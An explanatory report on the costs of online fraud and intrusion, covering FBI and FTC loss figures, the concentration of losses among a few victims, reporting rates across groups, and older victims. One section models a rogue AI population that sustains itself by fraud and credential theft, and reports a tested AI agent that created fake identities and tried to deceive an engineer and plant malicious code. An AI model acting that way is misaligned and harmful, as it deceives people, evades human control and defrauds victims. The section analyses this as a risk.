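# Who bears the costs of endemic online fraud and intrusion

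## What counts as a cost of online fraud and intrusion, and who can bear it?

Online fraud means deceiving a person or organisation through digital channels into handing over money or data. Intrusion means entering a computer, account or network without authorisation, whatever the intruder does afterwards. The two often occur together, as when a criminal breaks into a company's email and uses it to deceive customers, but either can happen alone. Both are common and long-standing. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes complaints from the public. It received about 50,000 in 2001 and just over a million in 2025, when complainants put their losses at $20.9 billion, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*.

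### How the main crimes work

Investment scams take more money than any other crime the FBI lists. The criminal contacts the victim by text message, social media, an advertisement or a dating app, moves the conversation to a messaging service, and directs the victim to a fake trading platform that shows invented profits. When the victim tries to withdraw money, the criminal demands "taxes" and "fees" and then disappears. Someone may then contact the victim and offer to recover the money for a charge.

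In a tech support scam, the criminal poses as a technician or customer-service agent, typically warns of a virus or a compromised account, and persuades the victim to pay for a repair, grant remote access or move savings somewhere supposedly safe. In similar scams, the criminal poses as a tax official, a police officer or a relative in trouble. Some criminals send a courier to the victim's door to collect cash or gold. The FBI received about 725 complaints involving couriers in 2025, with losses of $311.8 million, or about $430,000 per complaint.

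Business email compromise diverts payments that an organisation expects to make. The criminal poses as a colleague or supplier, often from a hijacked mailbox, and sends new bank details, so an employee pays a genuine bill into the criminal's account.

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's systems or data until the organisation pays a ransom. The attackers have to break in first, and they often copy files before locking them so that they can also threaten to publish them. An organisation with good backups can restore its systems without paying, but it must still find out how the attackers got in, and backups don't stop the attackers from publishing the copied files.

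In most of the frauds above, the victim makes the payment. Banks call this authorised payment fraud, to distinguish it from payments that a criminal makes without the victim's consent, for instance with a stolen card number. The distinction strongly affects whether a bank must refund the victim.

### Kinds of cost

A criminal's earnings are a poor guide to what a crime costs. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) compares online criminals to a thief who strips copper wire from a railway's signals, earns a little cash and leaves a repair bill in the tens of thousands. The paper separates criminal revenue from the cost to society, which is the sum of direct losses, indirect losses and defence costs. Direct losses are the damage to the victim, including the stolen money, the hours spent resetting accounts and the trouble that follows from an overdrawn one.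 Indirect losses fall on society because the crime exists at all, as when people stop trusting online banking. Defence costs cover prevention, from spam filters to police work.

In the study's most striking case, a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded a billion dollars. Those figures are old, but when the researchers repeated the study after seven years, they found the overall pattern of cybercrime much the same, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019).

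The UK Home Office's *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024* (Cornwell and Watkins, 2026) estimates that fraud against individuals and businesses in England and Wales cost £14.4 billion in the year to March 2024. About a quarter of this, £3.7 billion, went to fraudsters. Individuals lost £3.2 billion to fraudsters, and emotional harm, lost work and health care added almost £4 billion. Businesses with employees lost £0.5 billion to fraudsters, while guarding against fraud cost them £4.2 billion, mostly in staff time, training, software and the administration of insurance.

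Harm to health is the hardest of these to price. For each of three harms (fear, depression and anxiety), Cornwell and Watkins multiplied four numbers: the likelihood that a victim suffers it, the percentage by which it reduces quality of life, its duration as a fraction of a year, and the value of a year in full health, which the British government sets at £70,000 in 2022 prices. A victim whose quality of life fell by a tenth for six months would count as a cost of £3,500. All four numbers are open to dispute, but in practice the alternative is usually to count the harm as zero. Anderson and colleagues mostly disregarded distress because it is hard to measure and victims generally cannot sue for it.

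The costs of disruption and repair are easier to estimate in money, in principle, but loss figures often omit them. The FBI recorded about $32 million in ransomware losses in 2025, from some 3,600 complaints. That figure normally leaves out lost business, time, wages, files, equipment and the fees of outside repair firms, and some organisations report no loss at all. The FBI calls the total artificially low, so it is not evidence that ransomware does little damage.

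Online crime also harms people who lose a service because someone else was attacked. If ransomware locks a hospital's records and the hospital postpones a patient's operation, the patient is an identifiable person with an identifiable injury, but the criminals attacked the hospital. The patient's loss fits neither category well in Anderson and colleagues' scheme, because direct losses are those of the crime's victim and indirect losses generally cannot be traced to individuals. Cornwell and Watkins leave such cases out because they study fraud, whereas English law treats ransomware as computer misuse, and because they exclude crimes against the public sector.

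### The party attacked and the party that pays

The target of an online crime may not be the one who ends up poorer. In a hypothetical town, a finance clerk receives an email that appears to come from the contractor resurfacing a road and gives new bank details. The clerk sends $400,000 to the account, which belongs to a criminal. The contractor has done the work and still wants to be paid, so the town pays again. Nobody at the town hall has lost any personal money. If the bank cannot recover the first payment and the town has no insurance, residents bear the cost by paying higher taxes or going without repairs to another road. If the town is insured, part of the cost moves to the insurer, which passes it on to other towns through their premiums.

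National totals are not designed to track who ends up bearing a loss. Cornwell and Watkins leave refunds out of their sum because a refund transfers the loss from the customer to the bank without changing its size. This is the correct treatment for a total, but the total would be the same whether banks refunded everybody or nobody.

Who bears a loss matters a great deal because only some payers can spread it. A bank that refunds $50,000 divides the cost among millions of customers and shareholders, and a town that loses the same amount divides it among its taxpayers. A retired person who gets no refund bears the whole loss and has no future wages to replace it.

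### Where the figures come from

Complaint databases supply most of the figures in the news. The two largest in the United States are the FBI's IC3 and Consumer Sentinel, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, runs for law enforcement, and neither was set up to measure fraud. The FBI uses complaints to build cases and to alert banks, which can sometimes freeze stolen money before it moves on. Its analysts assign each complaint a single crime type, so a break-in that leads to a diverted payment appears under only one heading. Consumer Sentinel pools reports from many agencies and private organisations, and the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) describes them as unverified. Of 2.6 million fraud reports in 2024, 38% mentioned a loss; many of the rest came from people who had spotted a scam and wanted to warn others. The FTC's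 dollar figures include only losses between $1 and $999,999, so a reported loss of $2 million is left out.

With a million complaints to draw on, such databases can show how criminals operate and can catch rare, very large losses. They cannot show how common fraud is, because they contain only people who chose to report. Their totals are reported losses: money that victims told an official body they had lost. An adjusted loss is an estimate of the true total, which analysts make by dividing reported losses by an assumed reporting rate, and the gap between the two can be very wide. Once it allowed for underreporting, the FTC thought that American consumers might have lost as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, against the $12.5 billion that they reported. (The FBI uses the phrase "adjusted loss"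 for complaint figures that its analysts have corrected. Those are still reported losses.)

Random-sample surveys don't depend on victims coming forward, because the interviewers choose the respondents. The Crime Survey for England and Wales asks people about frauds whether or not they told the police. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) could therefore use it to establish that fraud in the year to March 2025 reached its highest level since the survey began counting it in the year to March 2017.

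Surveys are good at measuring how common fraud is but bad at measuring the largest losses. Cornwell and Watkins took their business figures from a survey of 3,477 firms, of which 533 had suffered fraud and could put a cost on it. If one defrauded firm in a thousand suffers a ruinous loss, a group of 533 has a 59% chance of containing no such firm. Even when a survey includes a large loss, it may record only a range. The top band for individuals was "£40,000 or more", and they entered every loss in it as £60,000.

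The third kind of source is the administrative records that hospitals, insurers, banks, courts and local governments keep for their own purposes. A researcher can compare a hospital's insurance claims before and during an attack and see what happened to every patient in the file, including those who never knew of the attack. These records omit what nobody had a reason to write down, such as a patient's worry while waiting or a visit that a patient never tried to make.

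### Averages and extremes

A hypothetical example with five victims shows why the choice of statistic matters. Their losses are $100, $200, $500, $1,200 and $48,000, for a total of $50,000.

The mean is the total loss divided by the number of victims, here $10,000, though none of the five lost close to that amount. The median is the middle loss when losses are ranked by size, here $500. A percentile is the loss that a given percentage of victims did not exceed. Only one victim in five lost more than $1,200, so $1,200 is the 80th percentile; in a larger set of cases, the 95th percentile is the loss that only 5% exceed. The top share is the fraction of the total that comes from the largest losses. In this group, the top 20% of victims, a single person, bore 96% of the total. If a survey missed that person, its mean would be $500 instead of $10,000.

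Real losses are similarly skewed. The median loss in the FTC's 2024 fraud reports was $497. Dividing the reported total by the number of reports with a loss gives a mean of around $12,600, about 25 times the median. The FBI calculates its "average loss" of $20,699 for 2025 differently, dividing the total by all complaints, including those from people who lost no money.

### Rogue AI and the nuisance scenario

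Human criminals commit most of these crimes today, but AI systems could come to support themselves through them. A rogue AI population consists of many copies of AI systems that run without any responsible human's control and obtain their own money and computing power. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model such a population as an ecologist would, by comparing additions with losses. Existing members add new ones by stealing access credentials, or by breaking into computers and installing a model there. Members are lost when they run out of money or when defenders find them and shut them down. If each member works alone, the population grows when κq > μ, where q is the chance that an attempt to add members succeeds, κ is the average number that a success adds, and μ is the fraction of members lost in the same period. If each success adds two members and a fifth are lost,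 q must exceed one in ten for the population to grow. In this basic model, the population either shrinks or keeps growing. It could settle at a steady size if growth made computing power scarcer or detection more likely, but Crawley and Tanaka only mention these effects and do not include them in the basic model. In the nuisance scenario, a rogue AI population persists and does continual harm but never grows into a catastrophic threat.

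The separate acts involved have already occurred. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that an AI agent under evaluation had created fake online identities and tried to deceive a software engineer and plant malicious code in a public software project, according to The Week's *How worried should we be about rogue AI agents?*. This misconduct took place during a test, and is far from evidence of a population of agents that can support itself financially. One view in the debate around the 2024 essay *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation* was that human countermeasures would keep such systems constantly on the defensive.

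Suppose a population of this kind took $200 million a year from Americans. That would be about 1% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, or around 60 cents per resident, and would hardly show in the annual figures. But the harm could still be intolerable for some if it meant $200,000 from each of a thousand retired people, or the collapse of a few hundred small firms.

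## How much of the total is lost by how few victims?

Complainants told the FBI that they lost $20.877 billion in 2025. Excluding the $1.6 billion lost by complainants abroad, an equal split among everyone in the United States would be about $56 each, which most households could absorb. But in cases involving cryptocurrency alone, more than 18,000 complainants lost over $100,000 each.

### The average complaint

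The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with a mean loss of $20,699 per complaint. The mean loss for business email compromise was more than a hundred times that for phishing, in which criminals pose as a real company to ask for passwords or financial details.

| Crime type, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Mean per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
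| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Tech support scams | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Personal data breach | 67,456 | $1.31 billion | $19,500 |
| Romance and similar scams | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
| Phishing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122 million | $1,400 |

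Investment fraud and business email compromise together produced less than a tenth of the complaints and 56% of the losses. Phishing produced 19% of the complaints and 1% of the losses. (About 240,000 complaints, with some $0.6 billion in losses, fall under none of the crime types that the FBI lists.)

Most complaints report no loss. In 2024, the latest year available, 256,256 of 859,532 complaints (30%) reported a loss, according to the FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report*. Fake messages about unpaid road tolls prompted 59,271 complaints that year, with combined losses of $129,624, or about $2 per complaint.

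The mean loss across all complaints in 2024 was $19,372. Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025) gave this as the loss of "the average victim", but it includes complaints that reported no loss. Among complaints that did report one, the mean was about $65,000. If the same proportion reported a loss in 2025, the mean for that year was about $69,000. These higher means still overstate a typical victim's loss, because a few very large losses pull them up.

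### Small losses and large ones

The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) shows the concentration more directly, because it groups the reported losses of all age groups by size. In 2024, people who lost less than $1,000 lost $154 million in all, while people who lost $1,000 or more lost $12.6 billion, about 80 times as much. Losses of at least $10,000 made up $11.8 billion of that. Of the people who reported a loss, 13% lost at least $10,000, and they bore 93% of the total.

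About a million fraud reports mentioned a loss in 2024. On that basis, roughly 130,000 people lost $10,000 or more, and their average loss was around $90,000. The other 860,000 or so lost about $1,100 on average. The larger losses fell on about one American in 2,600.

Losses are so unequal that what happens to most victims barely changes the total. If the authorities had prevented every loss under $1,000, the total would have fallen by about 1%. A new scam that took $100 each from a million people would add $100 million, about the same as one that took $90,000 each from 1,100 people.

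Some of this concentration could come from reporting habits, since people may be more likely to report a large loss than a small one, so the exact share is uncertain. The FTC tested an extreme case in which victims reported every loss of $10,000 or more but only a small percentage of smaller ones. Total losses then come to $31.3 billion, and the share from losses of $10,000 or more drops from 93% to 38%. But this case also implies at least 12 million victims of smaller frauds, so about 1% of victims would still have borne 38% of the losses.

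Investment fraud helps explain how losses get so large. A fake shop can take only the price of the goods, whereas a fake trading platform can take everything the victim owns or can borrow. In 2025 the FBI stopped one victim from withdrawing $750,000 from a retirement account to send to criminals, and another from selling a house to invest $500,000.

However, the amount lost is an imperfect measure of hardship. Someone with $5 million can lose $200,000 and still retire comfortably, while a loss of $2,000 can leave a poor household unable to pay its rent. The loss bands don't include victims' wealth, so nobody can tell from them how many of the 130,000 were ruined, or how many people were ruined by smaller losses.

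### Why survey totals are unstable

Unequal losses are a problem for random-sample surveys too. Florêncio and Herley (2016) explain why in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*. If researchers survey 1,000 people to estimate the losses of a population of 200 million, each respondent stands for 200,000 people, so every dollar a respondent claims to have lost adds $200,000 to the estimate. A single claimed loss of $50,000 adds $10 billion.

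Mistakes and lies about losses do not cancel out in surveys, because a respondent can exaggerate a loss without limit but cannot report one below zero. In 2006 the FTC surveyed 4,917 people about identity theft and discarded two answers, one because it did not describe identity theft and the other because it was inconsistent with the record. Including them would have raised the estimated total by $37.3 billion, from $15.6 billion to about $53 billion. The FTC's estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion, so the apparent drop and rebound in losses may have depended largely on how researchers treated a few extreme answers.

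The problem is worse when few people are victims. Florêncio and Herley model losses with a Pareto distribution, a standard description of very unequal quantities such as wealth. The share W of the total that belongs to the top fraction P of people is

W = P^((α − 2)/(α − 1)),

where α is greater than 2, and values closer to 2 mean more concentration. US household wealth fits an α of about 2.32, which gives the top 1% a third of the total and the top 5% almost half. Now suppose that a fraud affects 2% of the population. A survey of 1,000 people will find about 20 victims, so each victim makes up 5% of the group. If losses are as unequal as wealth, a single person's answer will supply about half of the estimate.

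Fraud losses are probably distributed more unequally than US wealth. A simple measure of inequality is the ratio of the mean to the median, which is about 4 for US wealth. In an older set of complaints to the FBI, Florêncio and Herley found a ratio of 9.7, which in their model means that 1% of victims bore 78% of the losses. The ratio in the FTC's 2024 fraud reports was about 25. Complaints may exaggerate the inequality if people with large losses report more often. Florêncio and Herley consider any ratio above about 4 a sign that a reliable survey would need an impractically large sample.

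They worry mainly about estimates that are too high, but a small survey that misses the worst losses will produce an estimate that is too low. Capping large answers, as Cornwell and Watkins in effect did with their top band, makes the estimate steadier but leaves out most of the money in a ruinous loss.

In one round of its survey of household wealth, the US Federal Reserve interviewed 3,824 randomly chosen households and 438 more from wealthy groups, so that its estimates for the richest households did not depend on a handful of answers. Fraud researchers cannot easily do the same because they don't know in advance who will lose a large sum, but complaints to the police could help them find people who already have.

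Complaint databases can contain errors of the same kind. The FBI lists $545.9 million in cryptocurrency losses for Oregon in 2025, but only $193.2 million in losses of every kind. Cryptocurrency losses are a subset of all losses, so at least one figure must be wrong. A single huge claim that analysts corrected in one table but missed in the other could explain the difference.

### Criminals' takings and everyone else's costs

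Stolen money is also only part of the cost of crime. Anderson and colleagues estimated in 2012 that tax and welfare fraud, old offences that people increasingly commit online, cost a typical citizen a few hundred pounds, euros or dollars a year. Payment card fraud and other crimes that the internet had substantially changed cost a few pounds or dollars, and crimes that exist only because of computers cost less than one pound or dollar. Indirect and defence costs roughly equalled what criminals earned from card fraud and similar crimes, but were around ten times what they earned from the new computer crimes.

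The 2019 update, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, estimated that payment fraud and similar crimes cost tens of dollars per citizen, while the new computer crimes still cost tens of cents. Defence against the infrastructure behind both cost tens of dollars. Clayton (2020), one of the researchers, rounded the defence figure to about $100 in a later presentation. These estimates could be off by a factor of several, but they still support the researchers' conclusion that governments should spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on catching criminals.

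Losses reported to the FBI have since risen from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, and fraud accounted for 85% of the 2025 figure. Theft may therefore make up a larger share of the total cost than it did at the time of the research.

Almost everyone who has a bank account or buys from a business also shares the cost of defence, paying a little towards fraud detection and security software, usually without noticing. A figure for the total cost of crime combines these small payments with the life savings lost by a much smaller group.

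### Trillion-dollar estimates

Global estimates are far less reliable than national ones. In March 2009 Edward Amoroso, AT&T's chief security officer, told a US Senate committee in written testimony that cybercrime revenues were about $1 trillion. Florêncio and Herley compare this with other public claims from about the same time, which put losses at $560 million, the cost to American companies at $10 billion a year, and annual damage at $100 billion. The claims do not all measure the same thing, but differences in definition do not easily explain a range of nearly 1,800 to one.

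Amoroso's trillion-dollar figure is not credible as an estimate of what online criminals earned. He gave no method for it, and Florêncio and Herley advise giving no weight to surveys that do not disclose their methods. A trillion dollars was also about $150 for every person alive in 2009, including the billions who had no internet access. Anderson and colleagues estimate a cost per person that high only for tax and welfare fraud, and only for a typical citizen of a rich country. Amoroso was describing revenue alone, so the full cost to society would have been higher still.

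In 2011 Detica, part of the defence company BAE, reported to the British government that cybercrime cost the country £27 billion a year, or about 1.8% of its economic output. Detica estimated that citizens lost £3 billion, the government £3 billion, and companies £21 billion, and it attributed the companies' losses to espionage and the theft of business secrets. Such losses are very hard to value, because a company whose designs are copied still has the designs, and the damage depends on sales it might have made in later years. Experts and the press widely disbelieved the corporate figure. The Ministry of Defence's chief scientist then asked for a more careful account, which became Anderson and colleagues' 2012 study.

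### What totals are good for

Annual totals can reveal a large change when an agency compiles them the same way each year. Between 2024 and 2025, complaints to the FBI rose by 17% and losses by 26%. Both rose for most of the main types of fraud, so a few extraordinary cases are unlikely to explain the whole increase, though some of it may be due to victims being more willing to report.

For a single crime type, the number of complaints is often a better guide to the trend than the amount lost. From 2023 to 2025, the FBI received between 49,000 and 57,000 complaints a year about goods or payments that never arrived, while the losses rose from $310 million to $785 million and then fell to $503 million. Ransomware complaints increased in both 2024 and 2025, but reported losses fell from $60 million to $12 million and then rose to $32 million.

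Totals are also useful for setting budgets. They give police a reason to focus on investment fraud, where a modest improvement would save more money than eliminating all phishing losses, and they let governments compare the price of a defence with the thefts it might prevent. Treating every stolen dollar alike is reasonable for these purposes, but not for judging whether victims can bear their losses, because 100,000 people who lose $60 each add the same $6 million to the total as 60 people who lose $100,000 each.

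## Who reports, and who is missing from the figures?

If only one in ten victims in every group reported, complaint totals would be far too low, but each group's share of complaints would still match its share of victims. When reporting rates differ between groups, those shares are wrong too, and a heavily affected group can look lightly affected. Researchers have measured reporting rates by asking victims whether they reported and by comparing lists of known victims with the complaints on file.

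### Asking victims

*To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Keith Anderson, 2021) uses surveys that the FTC sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. (Anderson is a former FTC economist, not the lead author of the 2012 study of cybercrime costs.) About 45% of victims had complained to someone other than family and friends. Most of them went to the seller or manufacturer, and some to a bank or card company. Only 4.8% of all victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private non-profit that takes complaints about companies. That share was around 20% for debt-relief fraud and below 1% for fraudulent weight-loss products.

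In the FTC's 2017 survey, the median fraud loss was $100, and three-quarters of victims who gave an amount had lost $250 or less.

*Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan 2021) found higher reporting rates than Anderson's surveys. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, the statistical office of the US Justice Department, had asked adults about seven kinds of fraud, and Morgan counted only people who had lost money and not got it back. Of these, 14% had told the police and 10% a federal consumer agency, a category that includes the FTC and the FBI's IC3. The frauds were costlier than those in Anderson's surveys, with an average loss of $1,090. This may explain part of the difference, since victims who went to the police had lost more, on average, than those who did not.

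### Matching victims to complaints

For *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2018), FTC economist Raval obtained the customer records of the companies in nine completed consumer protection cases and counted the complaints about each company in Consumer Sentinel. The study therefore did not have to rely on victims' memories.

| Case | Victims | Average loss (approx.) | Complaints per 1,000 victims |
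|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed company | 12,311,307 | $40–90 | 0.35 |
| Payday loan applications (Ideal) | 2,010,169 | $30–40 | 0.70 |
| Dietary supplements (SimplePure) | 681,124 | $90 | 0.95 |
| Computer security (WinFixer) | 304,493 | $60 | 3.5 |
| Payday loan applications (Platinum) | 69,576 | $110 | 7.3 |
| Money transfers for imposter scams (PHLG) | 2,641 | $500 | 109.4 |
| Business coaching (Guidance) | 6,696 | $1,600–8,000 | 28.8 |
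| Business opportunity (AdvStrategy) | 11,361 | $2,200 | 28.3 |
| Business opportunity (MoneyNow) | 1,801 | $2,800 | 143.8 |

The FTC takes from this research a reporting rate of 2.0% for cases with average losses under $1,000 and 6.7% for cases above that. Both rates match an unweighted average of the cases in the table, in which a company with 1,801 victims counts as much as one with 11,361. A single case also raises each average. The rate for small losses would be about 0.26% without PHLG, and the rate for larger losses would be 2.9% without MoneyNow. About 90% of the PHLG complaints had gone to Western Union or MoneyGram rather than to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

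The method could overstate or understate the rate at which victims complain. Raval needed at least 150 complaints about each company, which excludes frauds that hardly anyone reported and so could make the rate too high. It could also be too low, because Consumer Sentinel keeps complaints for only five years unless a legal team saves them, and some customers may never have noticed a $30 charge. The cases are weaker evidence for any exact rate than for the pattern that costlier frauds produce more complaints per victim.

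### From reported losses to an estimate of all losses

To estimate total losses for 2024, the FTC divides reported losses by these rates:

- Losses under $1,000: $154 million ÷ 0.020 = $7.7 billion
- Losses of $1,000 or more: $12.6 billion ÷ 0.067 = $188 billion

The sum is about $196 billion, of which the FTC attributes $81.5 billion to older adults (people aged 60 and over). About 96% of the total comes from the second line, where the 6.7% rate is based on three companies with about 20,000 victims in total. Excluding MoneyNow would lower the rate to 2.9% and raise the total to around $450 billion. Using only MoneyNow's rate of 14.4%, the total would be about $95 billion.

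A larger problem is that none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, while losses of that size make up $11.8 billion of the $12.6 billion. The FTC's low estimate, $31.3 billion in all and $10.1 billion for older adults, therefore assumes full reporting of these losses and keeps the other rates as they were. The whole gap between the two estimates comes from changing one unknown rate from 6.7% to 100%. The same method gives these totals for rates in between:

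| Assumed reporting rate for losses of $10,000 or more | All ages | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7% (FTC's high estimate) | $196 billion | $82 billion |
| 14% | $104 billion | $41 billion |
| 25% | $67 billion | $25 billion |
| 50% | $43 billion | $15 billion |
| 100% (FTC's low estimate) | $31 billion | $10 billion |

Some people who lose their savings tell nobody, so a reporting rate of 100% is too high. A rate of 6.7% is also unlikely, because it would mean that about 1.9 million people, or one American in 175, lost at least $10,000 in 2024. In Morgan's survey, one adult in 80 had lost any money to fraud in the previous year. Fraud has grown since 2017 and surveys miss some victims, so this comparison doesn't rule out the 1.9 million figure. But people report larger losses more often, and these losses averaged around $90,000, so the true rate is probably well above 6.7%.

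### A single multiplier

*The Scam Economy* (2026), by the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, estimates the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148.2 billion. It multiplies the $20.877 billion reported to the FBI by 7.1, on the grounds that only 14% of victims go to the police.

That 14% comes from Morgan and, like the FTC's 6.7%, is based on losses much smaller than those that make up most of the total. Investment fraud accounts for 41% of the losses reported to the FBI, but Morgan's survey included too few victims of it to calculate a reporting rate. Business email compromise accounts for another 15%, mostly from organisations, and the survey covered only individuals.

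The Consumer Federation of America acknowledges that its 14% reporting rate is a share of incidents, not dollars, and that people with large losses may be more likely to report. It nonetheless calls its $148 billion estimate a minimum. The figure is possible, but it is hard to defend as a minimum, because if victims report large losses more often, a multiplier based on small ones gives too high a total. The group also cites a 2025 Pew Research Center poll in which 26% of people who had lost money to an online scam or attack said they had contacted law enforcement. Dividing reported losses by that rate gives about $80 billion. Dividing by the 10% in Morgan's survey who told a federal consumer agency, arguably a closer match for an FBI database, gives $205 billion.

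The multiplier also doesn't help identify who is missing. The Consumer Federation of America applies 7.1 to every state, age group and crime type, so their rankings are the same as in the original complaints. For romance and similar scams, $929 million in reported losses becomes $6.6 billion. Morgan found that 37% of victims of "relationship and trust" fraud, a similar category, had gone to the police. At that rate, the total would be about $2.5 billion.

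### Communities that complain less

The customer records in the nine cases included addresses, so Raval could compare complaints with victims in each postal area. After allowing for other area characteristics, complaints per victim were 61% lower where all residents were Black than where none were, and 43% lower where all were Hispanic. They were 31% higher where median household income was twice as high. The share of residents with a college education made no clear difference.

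Anderson found, by contrast, that more educated victims were more likely to complain, and that differences between racial and ethnic groups were not statistically significant overall. Anderson had data on individuals, but so few of them complained to an official body that moderate differences between groups would be hard to detect. Raval had thousands of complaints but knew only where the complainants lived, so he could not tell whether an area had few complaints per victim because Black victims there complained less or because all victims there did.

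Raval tested two common explanations for the racial gap. If victims did not realise that they had been cheated, or did not know where to complain, the gap should shrink when losses run to thousands of dollars. For these cases, it was wider in Black areas (80%, against 52% for small losses) and narrower but still large in Hispanic areas (47%, against 76%). If distrust of government were the reason, the gap should be smaller for complaints to the Better Business Bureaus. It was smaller in Black areas but larger in Hispanic areas. Raval favours a third explanation, weaker trust in other people and a sense of exclusion from society, though the evidence for it is mostly indirect. In a national survey, 39% of white Americans said that most people can be trusted, compared with 16% of Black and 17% of Hispanic Americans.

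Unequal reporting, whatever its cause, can have a large effect on the figures. In 2015, areas where almost everyone was Black produced 30% to 40% more complaints per head than areas with no Black residents. After Raval corrected for unequal reporting, their victimisation rate was about 3.5 times as high. Areas that were almost entirely Hispanic produced about half as many complaints as areas with no Hispanic residents, but their corrected victimisation rate was 10% higher.

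Morgan's survey, which did not depend on complaints, found a smaller gap: 1.67% of Black adults had been victims in the previous year, against 1.19% of white and 1.15% of Hispanic adults. Both studies found that Black Americans are victims more often than white Americans, but only Raval's suggests that complaints understate the difference. Morgan's gap of about 40% is roughly the same as the one in the uncorrected complaints.

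### Age, shame and the effort of reporting

Some of the oldest victims appear in the data only because someone else reported for them. About 16% of the reports made directly to the FTC in 2024 about people aged 80 and over came from another person, such as an adult child, spouse or carer, compared with 2% for people in their thirties. The median loss for people aged 80 and over was $6,000 in reports made by someone else and $1,650 across all reports. Relatives may notice only the larger losses, or may not bother to report the smaller ones. People with nobody to check their bank statements are probably missing from the data more often, though complaint data cannot confirm this.

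Only 45% of fraud reports in 2024 included the person's age, although those reports accounted for 73% of the reported losses. To estimate older adults' losses, the FTC assumed that, among people who lost similar amounts, those who left out their age were as likely to be older adults as those who gave it.

The evidence that shame keeps victims from reporting fraud is weak, though it is a common explanation. A 2016 FTC report, which Raval quotes, mentions "a general reluctance and embarrassment to report fraud", based on what people said at workshops and conferences. The Consumer Federation of America suggests that victims of romance scams are especially reluctant. Yet in Morgan's survey, victims of relationship and trust fraud went to the police almost four times as often as people who had paid for fake products or services. The relationship and trust fraud victims had also lost the most on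 average, $3,610, and many had been deceived by someone posing as a relative or friend, which may be less embarrassing than a false romance.

Surveys are a poor way to measure how often shame stops victims from reporting fraud, because a victim who hides a loss from the police may also hide it from an interviewer. A review by the Stanford Center on Longevity, cited by the Consumer Federation of America, found that many victims do not admit to fraud in surveys, with error rates as high as 78%. If those victims also avoid the authorities, surveys overstate how common reporting is.

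Some victims give up before finishing the complaint form. In October 2020 the FTC replaced its complaint website with one that was shorter and easier to use. *Amplifying Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2024) compared daily complaints in the 60 days before and after the change. Online complaints rose immediately by 28%, because a larger share of visitors finished the form, though the number of visitors did not increase.

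The redesign brought in more complaints but did much less to correct the imbalance between groups in who reported. Grosz and Raval estimated complainants' race from their names and found that complaints rose 31% among white consumers, 27% among Black consumers and 24% among Latino consumers. Complaints rose by similar amounts among people under 40 and over 60. They rose somewhat more in areas that had previously filed few complaints relative to their number of victims. The FTC, citing the same study, says the largest increase was among older adults. This may be because complaints from older people kept rising in the weeks after the launch, though the immediate jump was no larger for them than for other age groups.

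### Organisations

Organisations have their own reasons not to report, including the fear that customers will leave. In the British government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey, 40% of affected businesses and 36% of affected charities reported a breach or attack to someone outside the organisation. Those reports did not necessarily go to the authorities, so the rates are more comparable to the 45% of Anderson's victims who complained to anyone beyond family and friends than to Anderson's 4.8%. On that comparison, organisations are not obviously more likely to report than individuals.

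Even when an organisation reports an attack, it may leave out the cost. The FBI calls its 2025 total of $32 million in ransomware losses artificially low. That total works out at about $9,000 per complaint, less than a tenth of the mean for business email compromise. Multiplying it by 7.1 to adjust for the reporting rate would raise it to about $230 million, but would still count a hospital that left the loss field blank as having lost nothing.

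### Which comparisons survive

Suppose that groups A and B report losses R_A and R_B, and that the shares of their losses that reach the authorities are r_A and r_B. The true ratio of their losses is then

(R_A ÷ R_B) × (r_B ÷ r_A).

A comparison of reported losses is safe if the gap between them is much larger than any plausible difference in reporting rates. Reported losses from investment fraud in 2025 were 40 times those from phishing. For the true totals to be equal, investment victims would have to report 40 times as large a share of their losses as phishing victims do, but the FTC's two reporting rates differ by a factor of about three.

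Comparisons by age are reasonably reliable. The FTC's high and low estimates of older adults' losses differ eightfold in dollars, but older adults bear 42% of all losses in one and 32% in the other. Both shares depend on the assumption that older and younger victims with similar losses report equally often. Anderson found no significant link between age and complaining, and Raval found no clear effect of an area's median age on reporting, though neither had much evidence on very large losses. The comparison is weakest for people over 80, who rely most on others to report for them.

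Complaint counts are unreliable for comparing racial groups, since Raval's correction makes one gap several times larger and reverses another. They also understate fraud in poorer areas relative to richer ones. Surveys such as Morgan's or the Crime Survey for England and Wales are better for both comparisons, but only of how often people are defrauded.

Comparisons between individuals and organisations are also unreliable, at least for ransomware, because the recorded losses omit most of the damage. These American rates can't be assumed to apply to poorer countries, where data are even scarcer.

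## Do older people lose more to online fraud?

In the United States, older adults report losing money to fraud slightly less often than younger adults, but those who do typically lose more. A few thousand of them lose so much that the age group's share of total losses is far above its share of the population. Journalists writing about fraud and age often mix up these three measures: how often older adults are victims, how much each victim loses, and their share of all losses.

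### How often older adults lose money

Older adults send the FTC more fraud reports per person than younger adults do, but in about 74% of those reports they lost no money. Adjusted for population, FTC data show that in 2025 older adults were 14% less likely than people aged 18 to 59 to report losing money (Almazora, 2026, *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says*). They were also less likely to report a loss in 2024 and in earlier years.

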